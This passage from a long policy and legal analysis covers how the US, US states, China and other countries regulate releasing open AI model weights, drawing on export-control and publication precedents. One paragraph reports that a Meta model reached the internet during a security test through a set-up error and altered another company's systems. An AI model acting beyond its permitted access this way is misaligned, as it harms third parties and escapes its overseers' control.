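Open weights reverse the legal difficulties. Sending the files to someone abroad clearly transfers the technology, but publishing them takes them outside the regulations. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights before the letter arrived, BIS would probably have had no controlled item to license. The essay suggests that the exemption for published material might help Anthropic too, but this seems doubtful because the public had access only to the model's answers.

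Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a series of such letters can become policy without public debate. Private letters would be an especially poor way to carry out a treaty, because the other parties could not check a restriction that the United States imposed in secret.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Under the regulations, these might include the chips that foreign developers need to train a model and unpublished weights that a company sends to a foreign partner, both of which BIS can control. BIS can also put a foreign developer on the Entity List, which restricts exports to that company. None of these measures would prevent an American from downloading the company's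 models, or affect copies that people already have. Cloud companies may be the hardest case. BIS warned them in the 2025 rule that they could be liable for helping a customer who trained a controlled model and exported it without a licence. But BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, so it would probably need new authority to require cloud companies to stop customers from running a dangerous published model.

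### The policy dispute of 2026

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier AI. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the order sets up classified benchmarks for designating "covered frontier models" and invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) still puts "voluntary" in quotation marks, because the government could threaten immediate export controls against a company that declined. That threat is much weaker against a company about to publish its weights.

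The argument over open models grew after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. When White House officials accused the company of training the model on Fable's answers, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. Nearly 200 start-ups asked the administration not to ban Chinese open-weight models, and two days later, on 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Within days the letter had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon.

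The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to use targeted legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models. They also argued that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that defenders need open models. Their best example is Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model after the July break-in, but it does little to justify publishing every model, because a closed provider could also give vetted security teams a version with fewer refusals. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further than the letter and proposes abandoning export controls that do not achieve their aims, while keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread.

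Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Besides testing, he wanted tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation. These two measures would slow foreign developers and protect Anthropic's business, and they could lengthen the capability lag. But only testing would catch a dangerous model whose developer had the chips and built it without distillation.

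A common objection to American restrictions, made in Just Security, is that the rest of the world would build on Chinese models instead. Universities and governments that cannot train a large model would still want one they can adapt. This is a serious argument against a purely American ban. It is weaker against a treaty that also binds China, although such a treaty would have to offer those users something in return.

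In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) reported on 13 August that the administration had apparently left open-weight models out of its voluntary review, and noted that the government had disclosed little about the programme. The exclusion seems to cover both Chinese and American models. CAISI had already tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, so the government may still test open models despite the exclusion, but such testing would depend on an arrangement with each developer.

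MacCarthy illustrates the result with Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of a set-up mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, which would face less federal scrutiny because it was open. MacCarthy would instead test all capable models and ban those that fail, enforcing the ban through hosts and cloud companies. To the objection that criminals would ignore a ban, he replies that gun laws work despite the same complaint. The comparison is too favourable to his proposal, because model weights are much easier to copy than guns. He is more convincing when he argues that ordinary companies would stop using a banned model, and that China would have more reason to negotiate common tests if foreign developers had to pass American ones to reach American customers.

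### State laws

California's legislature tried to put conditions on release in 2024. Its bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if the model was unreasonably likely to cause mass casualties or similarly grave harm. Developers would also have remained responsible for versions fine-tuned by other people, unless the fine-tuning was very large and expensive. This addressed the main danger of open weights directly, but it also made developers responsible for strangers' changes, and many supporters of open models opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting, among other things, that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

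The federal approach NTIA had recommended that July depended on comparing evidence about open models with specified thresholds. CAISI now collects some of that evidence, but the benchmarks under the 2026 order are classified, so a developer preparing a release can't check for itself where the government would set the threshold.

California returned to the subject in 2025 with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but relies on disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model before deploying it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so an open-weight developer has the same duties as a closed one. The law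 doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing weights, and it sets no level of danger above which they must keep the weights private.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315.

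The threshold in California's law, 10^26 operations, may matter more than the duties the law imposes, because the strongest open models may all fall below it. The estimates for gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 405B are all well below that figure. By the usual approximation, Kimi K3 would reach it only if Moonshot had trained the model on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1. ECCN 4E091 might have missed these models for the same reason, even without its exemption.

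### Are weights speech?

A law that requires permission to publish weights would almost certainly face a challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. An essay in Lawfare adds that weights generally express nothing, and that a limit on transferring them concerns what they do. Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite view, that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to the strongest protection.

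The first view seems more persuasive for the files themselves, because nobody learns a developer's opinions by reading the billions of numbers in them. But developers choose what their models will output, and a court might see a ban on a model as a ban on its output.

How courts classify model weights determines what the government must prove to defend a restriction on releasing them. If weights are not speech, the government needs little more than a sensible reason. If they combine speech with function, as some courts found for encryption code, the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. If they are pure speech, the interest must be compelling and the restriction as narrow as possible. A limit based on a model's demonstrated ability to help build a biological weapon would be easier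 to defend under either speech test than one based on training compute, which would also restrict harmless models.

Requiring permission before release is harder to defend than penalizing a release afterwards. If the requirement applies to speech, it is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the leaked Pentagon Papers. To justify a prior restraint on national security grounds, the government would have to show that publication creates an imminent threat. Research papers are plainly speech, so a licensing law should cover the weights and leave scientists free to write about them.

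Even a valid licensing system may need procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to forbid a film, and bear the burden of proof. The Court later relaxed these demands for permits that do not depend on content, but still expected clear standards and access to a judge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech and concludes that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections regardless. This seems especially prudent for a treaty, because if a court struck down the American licensing law, the United States could become the permitting country.

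In a release law, these safeguards might be a published list of forbidden capabilities and a fixed testing period, such as the 30 days in the executive order. When that period ended, the agency would have to go to court or let the release proceed.

The burden of proof would be the hardest part, because an American agency could not block a release on results as uncertain as those of Hong and colleagues. If treaty drafters agreed in advance which specific test results count as sufficient evidence, they could narrow the gap between the United States and countries that put the burden on developers. American judges would still decide whether those results were sufficient.

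If an equivalent model is already available from a host abroad, the government will struggle to show in a constitutional challenge that stopping an American developer from releasing its own prevents any harm. A treaty that bound the other countries capable of producing such models would therefore make an American restriction more effective and easier to defend in court.

### What an implementing statute could use

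A treaty would not remove these limits. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court's leading opinion held that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress from the Constitution's restraints. The Court may also read an implementing law narrowly if its wording is vague. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act to a woman who had tried to poison her husband's lover, because Congress had not clearly extended the Act to local crimes. A law governing open-weight releases should therefore explicitly name publication, derivative models and hosts.

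| Measure | Existing authority |
|---|---|
| Licence for exporting closed weights | Yes, through a control like ECCN 4E091 |
| Licence for publishing dangerous weights | Possibly, through a new exception to section 734.7, subject to the First Amendment |
| Mandatory tests before any release | No general authority |
| Duty on hosts to refuse or delete unapproved weights | No general authority |
| Ban on American companies using unapproved foreign weights | Doubtful |

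BIS could add the exception fairly quickly. Posting the weights would then need a licence, because foreigners can download anything on the open internet. A developer could still give the weights without a licence to every American who proved their nationality, and one of those people could leak them. An agency can also withdraw its own rules, as the Commerce Department did with the 2025 control after four months. Other countries would have more reason to trust a statute, because only Congress can repeal it.

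Sanctions law is an uncertain basis for a ban on using foreign weights. The Harvard essay explains that the main emergency statute bars controls on "informational materials", which may include weights. A new statute could avoid that limit, but it would still be subject to the First Amendment.

Only Congress could require hosts such as Hugging Face to check that a regulator has approved a large new model before they publish it. Hosts currently have no general duty to do this, and federal law shields them from most civil liability for what their users upload. The requirement would also affect foreign developers who want American users.

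## China's draft export controls and the laws of other countries

Most capable open-weight models come from China. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries issued Announcement 48, a draft that would put the weights of the largest and highest-ranked models under export control. The draft is more lenient on open-source release than on most other ways of sending a model abroad, but its wording leaves some doubt about whether a Chinese developer would need a licence to publish weights for the first time.

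### What the draft would control

The draft would amend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The July 2025 edition, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, prohibits the export of some technologies and lists many more as restricted, which means exporters need a licence. A separate law controls certain goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses, as 刘, 蒋 and colleagues explain in *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026). The catalogue applies to transfers out of China, so it would not limit what people in China do with a model.

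The Ministry of Commerce's own text, 商务部's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), proposes 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the entry on large models. A developer would need a licence to export a model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

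- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk (2026) adds that the entry covers key checkpoints, so a developer could not avoid it by handing over a nearly finished version.

Other entries depend on the data used in training. Under China's Data Security Law, important data is roughly data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health, and core data is a smaller, more sensitive class. The draft would prohibit exporting a model trained on core data and then offered as a service, and would require a licence for one trained on important data. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, points out that these entries can apply even if the data never leaves China.

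The important-data entry does not cover a model if the public could lawfully obtain the data. It also does not cover a model if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the important data. For a model trained on 16 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 16 billion tokens, if the ministry counts in tokens. The entry seems aimed more at protecting Chinese secrets than at preventing misuse, since it could cover a small and harmless model.

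The entries on hacking are closer to the dangers a treaty would address. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, if it meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exports of AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence.

### Which models the triggers would catch

The compute trigger is set at 10^26 operations, the same as California's threshold. According to ChinaTalk, current estimates put every Chinese model released by 20 October below that level. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

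Four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would also qualify. This trigger works better for Chinese models than the compute trigger because many of them use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which keeps training compute low for their size. But a developer could avoid the rule by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. No model from DeepSeek or Z.ai had passed two trillion by October, so the size limit would miss Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which AISI placed only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

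The ranking trigger could cover GLM-5.2 and many other models. ChinaTalk reports that a model could rank in the top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures, and that the draft does not name a ranking body. A cheap, popular model could qualify through usage alone. In the week of 9 to 15 November, customers of the marketplace OpenRouter ran 119.1 trillion tokens through Chinese models, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily (人民日报).

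Rankings are hard to apply to a first release, because a model that nobody outside the company has used has no public ranking and no usage to count. If the developer first offers the model through an API and publishes the weights later, as Moonshot did with K3, rankings may exist by the time the weights are released. If it publishes the weights on the first day, the ministry would have to rely on the developer's own results. A model also drops out of the top ten as better ones appear, a weakness this trigger shares with the EU's standard for high-impact capabilities but not with China's fixed size limit.

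### Whether a first posting needs a licence

Announcement 48 excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing, academic papers or other means. Kimi K3's weights have been public since July, so the proposed controls would not apply to them. As with the American exemption, it is less clear whether the exclusion covers the upload that first makes weights public.

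If the exemption for public-domain technologies covers a model's first open-source release, developers could publish restricted models without seeking permission. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) gives this reading some support. It describes technologies that have entered the public domain through open-source release as exempt, and mentions no licence for publishing them. But it mostly concerns solar technology and does not discuss a first release.

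The ministry's answers to journalists suggest that open-sourcing AI technology would require a licence. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), its spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the exports that would get automatic licences or similar easing. The spokesperson separately addressed technology that is already public, which would fall outside the controls. An automatic licence for open-sourcing would have little purpose if that exclusion already covered a first release. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an editorial defending the draft, describes the promised treatment as "immediate approval upon filing".

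Early practice also suggests that the ministry regards open-sourcing as an export. Its registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk. On 22 October, a state broadcaster said on social media that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-sourcing and licensing abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The post does not establish that open-sourcing alone required registration, because licensing technology to foreign users would have required it anyway, and the post as reported does not say which company did what.

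The rules on prohibited technologies also suggest that a first posting is an export. The public-domain exclusion applies to these technologies too, so if it covered a first posting, a company forbidden to sell a tool for writing malicious code to one foreign customer could lawfully post it for anyone to download. The ministry probably did not intend this. If posting is an export, the company could not lawfully post the tool at all, because Akin reports the automatic licences only for restricted technologies.

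On this evidence, a developer would probably need a licence to post a restricted model for the first time, and would normally get it at once. A developer seems unlikely to avoid this requirement by posting first on ModelScope, the Chinese host, and arguing that the weights became public inside China. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and people abroad can download from ModelScope too.

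The ministry's control over releases would depend on whether it can refuse a licence. Under World Trade Organization rules on imports, a licence is automatic only if the authorities approve every application. If the Chinese ministry uses "automatic" in the same sense, it could learn of a release in advance but could not stop it on safety grounds. If it can withhold the easing from models it considers dangerous, China would already have a way to carry out a treaty duty to test models before release. Akin notes that the ministry has not published all the details, and JT&N warns companies not to rely on the easing until the final rules appear.

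The draft would also encourage companies to keep weights in China. The spokesperson said that offering a restricted model to foreigners through an API or an app would not count as exporting it, but installing it on infrastructure abroad would. The American directive on Anthropic's models, by contrast, covered access. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device would also fall outside the Chinese controls, although these versions normally include weights that the user can copy.

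### Registration and the state of the draft

One duty, already in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or pass control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can require registration in other cases. The duty also covers exports that were already under way on that date. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and then report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value.

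The form fits a public release badly because there is no single recipient or destination. Still, an open licence lets people abroad use Chinese technology. JT&N gives the licensing of model weights as an example of an export that companies must register, though it may mean a contract with one customer. Registration is not the same as approval, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro after the duty to register began, so the interim system did not prevent the release of a model well above the size limit.

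Comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the amendments as a proposal on 3 December. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the ministries adopt a final catalogue, because weights already public would stay outside the controls.

### How firmly Beijing supports open release

On 17 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." He also called for security and controllability and for better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them. He notes that the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, written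 before anyone had large language models in mind, and disagrees with some observers who took the speech as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risk.

Webster thinks the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, so officials must have found the risks of models like Kimi K3 acceptable. Open models bring China goodwill and customers, and challenge the high prices of American companies. They also help Chinese developers that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the government to restrict releases, because it already monitors the domestic internet closely. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason for a crackdown.

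The draft, published two months later, fits his reading fairly well. The options under discussion in July ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The ministry proposed rules near the lenient end for open-source release, but a ban on exporting the most dangerous hacking tools.

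In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have already reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba unveiled the newest version of its flagship Qwen without releasing the weights. The draft probably influenced some of these decisions, but Alibaba may also have withheld its weights in order to sell access. Ding and Anderson also report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Official support for openness still continued. The People's Daily article of 21 November welcomed Kimi K3.1 Pro and argued that open models give developing countries advanced capabilities at low cost.

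If Beijing relies on informal pressure, the catalogue will not fully show what Chinese developers feel free to publish. This would make a treaty harder to verify, because other governments could check releases against a published rule but might not notice when officials stopped pressing companies to hold back.

China's existing rules do not fill the gap. JT&N's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026) explains that the country's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. A company that only uploads weights for others to run may therefore have no duties under the measures. Most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot, and the measures cover that service, but they do not amount to a safety test of the weights.

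### South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, India and the United Arab Emirates

None of these countries has a general ban on releasing the weights of capable models. For now, this matters less than the Chinese and American rules, because these countries' developers are further from the frontier.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating release. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce a system's risks throughout its life, and to send the results to the science ministry, if the system's training compute exceeds a limit set by decree. The decree sets the limit at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. On ChinaTalk's figures, no Chinese model released by October would reach the limit. The Act has no exemption for open-source models, but it does not say whether posting free weights counts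 as providing AI. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no rules on releasing models and no penalties. It calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful cases and offer guidance. Japan's export rules are clearer than China's about making technology public for the first time. An ordinance under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act exempts technology that is already public and transactions intended to make technology public, such as submitting a paper to a journal. A developer that posted weights for everyone to download could probably rely on the second exemption, even if Japan added model weights to its control list.

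The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, and AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The Export Control Act 2002 limits what ministers can do without new legislation. Section 8 bars export orders from restricting the act of making information generally available to the public, unless the restriction is necessary and no broader than it needs to be. It is unclear whether weights count as information in this sense. The Export Control Order 2008 treats technology as public if people can pass it on freely, ignoring restrictions that arise only from copyright. A developer using a licence like Tencent's, which excludes certain territories, might therefore lose the exemption for public technology in the United States but keep it in Britain. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, targeted one narrow class of model. It included an offence of making or supplying image generators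 designed to produce child sexual abuse material.

India briefly asked for approval before release. On 1 March 2024, its information technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. After complaints from start-ups and investors, the ministry replaced the advisory two weeks later and dropped the permission requirement. In guidelines from November 2025, the government advised relying on existing laws for the time being. India's 2005 law on weapons of mass destruction excludes information in the public domain from its definition of technology, but does not specify whether the act of publishing is exempt. After a release, the government could use section 69A of the Information Technology Act to block a host's pages on grounds such as national security.

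The United Arab Emirates has promoted open release, and its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute has published the weights of its Falcon models since 2023. The country has relied on strategies and a non-binding AI charter instead of a general AI statute. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws, a 2023 regulation covers the use, but not the publication, of autonomous systems that process personal data. The 2021 federal law on exports of sensitive goods does not mention model weights. A company that wanted to publish a model restricted by its home country would find money, data centres and few legal obstacles in the Emirates.

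The table below compares these rules with those of the EU and the United States. It leaves out two American measures that have ended. The Commerce Department had withdrawn its directive on Anthropic's models by early July, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen. A rule on remote access to chips, in force since 19 November, revoked the earlier AI diffusion arrangements, including the control on closed weights, according to AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026).

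| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Treatment of release | Duties before release | Power after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk | Allowed; partial exemption for open-source models below systemic risk | Notify, test and reduce risks above the trigger; copyright policy and data summary for all | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| United States (federal) | None | Published weights outside export control | None | None over published copies; sanctions possible against foreign developers |
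| California | 10^26 FLOP | Allowed; counts as deployment | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Incident reports; no recall |
| China (draft) | 10^26 FLOP, two trillion parameters or top-ten rank; separate data and hacking entries | Probably an export with an automatic licence; prohibited technologies barred | Registration now, though its scope is unsettled; licence later | Public weights leave the catalogue's scope |
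| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP plus conditions on technology and risk | No specific rule or exemption | Assess and reduce risks; report results | Minister can order violations stopped or corrected |
| Japan | None | No specific rule; export law exempts making technology public | None | Investigation and guidance |
| United Kingdom | None | No general rule; public technology exempt from export control | None; AISI tests are voluntary | No power specific to weights |
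| India | None | No specific rule | None since March 2024 | Government can block access to hosts |
| United Arab Emirates | None | No specific rule | None | No power specific to weights |

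## Older regimes: how treaties and export controls have treated published information

The United States, Britain and Japan have similar exemptions for published technology in their export controls. All three belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate these controls. The Arrangement has a common exemption for published information but leaves each state to apply it. Governments have still tried to control the publication of some material, including encryption software, a paper on bird flu and designs for 3D-printable guns.

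### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 participating states, according to its plenary statement of December 2025. They agree on one list of weapons and another of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Arrangement is not a treaty. Each state writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

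The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement act by consensus, so any of them can block a change. The European Commission (2025) reported that Russia's behaviour since its attack on Ukraine had made agreement difficult and limited the number of changes to the list. EU governments responded by committing to control additional items anyway. The Arrangement's *Control Lists* page does not list China as a member, so a release rule that relied on this group would not bind Chinese developers.

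Changes to the Wassenaar list also take a long time to reach national law. The United States adopted the December 2015 changes in September 2016, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016). The EU's November 2025 list follows the December 2024 Wassenaar list, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). These delays, nine and eleven months, are longer than most recent estimates of the capability lag. If governments took as long to adopt a new entry for a dangerous capability, someone might publish an open model with that capability before the entry took effect.

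General notes at the front of the dual-use list in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempt published information. The technology note reads, "Controls do not apply to 'technology' 'in the public domain'". It also exempts basic scientific research, and a separate note exempts software in the public domain. The EU's dual-use list (2025) has a similar exemption even for nuclear technology. The EU did not amend any of the list's general notes in November 2025.

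The GNU Project's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that "public domain" here covers anything people may pass on freely, even if it is copyrighted. The weights of a typical open model would therefore be exempt whether a government classed them as software or as technology. If states added dangerous weights to the list without changing the notes, those weights would still be exempt once published.

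The notes exempt what "has been made available", so, like the American rule, they leave it unclear whether a first posting is exempt. Zeitouni (2022), in a law journal note on free and open-source software, criticises the American exemption more broadly. He argues that regulators have in effect labelled public software harmless to national security, whatever a particular program can do. This probably does little damage for most software, but a release rule would exist because some models are dangerous when public.

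### Encryption software in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, the United States classed most encryption software as a munition because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide messages from American agencies. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a scientific paper, in source code and in plain English instructions, according to LexPlug's case summary *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish, and he sued in 1995. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) reports that courts almost never reviewed export decisions, so a constitutional claim was about the only way to challenge one.

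A federal district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996. The government then moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the court found the new rules unconstitutional too, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* recounts. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher called the rules "a prepublication licensing scheme". The panel objected that officials had unlimited discretion and that the rules did not guarantee prompt decisions or review by a judge.

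The court soon withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case with more judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back in April 2000. That month a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but the Supreme Court never settled the matter.

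By then, strong encryption was widely available outside the United States. PGP, an email encryption program by the American Phil Zimmermann, had reached other countries soon after its release in 1991. Because the export rules did not cover printed books, PGP's makers printed the source code of a new version on about 6,000 pages in 1997, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Programmers in Canada, Australia and Germany also wrote strong encryption software and published it from there.

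Although American law forbade this, these countries could permit it without departing from the common list. Wassenaar's exemption for public-domain software covers encryption, unlike its exemption for software sold in shops. The GNU Project, which develops free software, had feared that a revision of the list would restrict free encryption programs, but concluded that it would not. It added that the United States was still seeking such restrictions.

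In January 2000, the Commerce Department began letting people post encryption source code online without a licence if they told the government where to find it. The availability of foreign encryption products was probably a major cause of the change. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 such products from 35 countries, and American companies complained that export controls were losing them sales to foreign rivals while achieving little.

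But foreign availability alone had not been enough to loosen export controls. The new rules came more than eight years after PGP spread abroad. When President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, he declared in his order that exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad. By late 1999, his administration also faced the Bernstein litigation, a bill in Congress to relax the controls, and growing demand for secure online trade.

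Anyone determined to get strong encryption could get it from countries with more permissive laws. American law still affected what many ordinary people used, since American companies shipped web browsers with weakened encryption to foreign customers. The EU's rules could have a similarly uneven effect on open-weight models.

### The Dutch licence for an influenza paper

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Fouchier wanted to publish the method in the American journal *Science*. An American biosecurity advisory board first recommended leaving out some of the methods, but in March 2012 it supported publishing a revised paper, although a third of its members disagreed (Enemark 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*).

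The Dutch government then intervened because the EU's dual-use list included the virus. The EU regulation also controlled technology for producing listed items, and counted sending it electronically outside the Union as an export. Henk Bleker, the responsible state secretary, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that publication was not banned but exporting the manuscript required a licence. The distinction made little practical difference, because Fouchier could not publish in *Science* without sending the manuscript to the United States. Sending it without a licence could have meant up to six years in prison.

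The Dutch government (2012) met with international experts on 23 April and granted the licence four days later. *Science* published the paper that June. The medical centre nevertheless challenged the licence requirement in court, relying on the exemptions for public-domain information and basic scientific research.

A district court rejected both arguments in September 2013. It found that the paper went beyond known methods, so its contents were not already in the public domain. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the court saw making the virus airborne as a practical goal, and held that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic research. The court read the exemptions narrowly because of the need to prevent the spread of weapons, and cited states' duty under United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 to do so for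 biological weapons.

Under this reasoning, a developer would need a licence to post a controlled model's weights for the first time, since new weights are not yet public. The reasoning also shows that an international duty can change how a judge reads a national exemption. An AI treaty might similarly change how judges read export laws that now exempt published technology, at least in countries where free-speech law allows it.

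However, an appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside in mid-2015 on procedural grounds. The medical centre had applied for a licence and received it, so it had suffered no damage and had no remaining legal interest in the case. The court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could require a licence. In an interview in The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, the Dutch biosecurity expert Koos van der Bruggen said that researchers generally assumed they still needed a licence, and that anyone who disagreed would have to go to court before applying for one.

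Enemark describes the Dutch decision as the first in Europe to require an export permit before a scientist could submit a paper to an international journal. The regulation applied directly in every member state, but national authorities interpreted it and issued the licences. They can also add their own controls. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that Spain, the Netherlands and Finland contributed to the latest compilation of national additions, which other members may choose to enforce. In Belgium, Flanders and Wallonia each have their own export decree, according to the European Commission (2026). National laws with identical wording could therefore still lead to different decisions on a model's release. The AI Act reduces this problem by having the Commission enforce its rules on models.

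The United States treated similar research in almost the opposite way. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had also made a virus with an H5 protein spread between ferrets, and *Nature* published its paper in May 2012. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article on a later experiment with horsepox, explains that American research becomes subject to export control if the researchers do not share it openly. If Kawaoka's team had held back the details, it would therefore have needed a licence to discuss them with foreign health officials, but it needed none to publish them. Dutch law governed Fouchier's paper, but refusing permission to publish it could not have kept Kawaoka's related findings from the public.

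Enemark mainly objects that the Dutch government could only refuse a licence or allow full publication. He proposes a permit to send such findings to named researchers, and would also give the findings to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention. Giving every member country a copy would be a poor model for sharing weights, because a leak like LLaMA's would be likely. Governments could share the results of safety tests instead.

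### Files for printable guns

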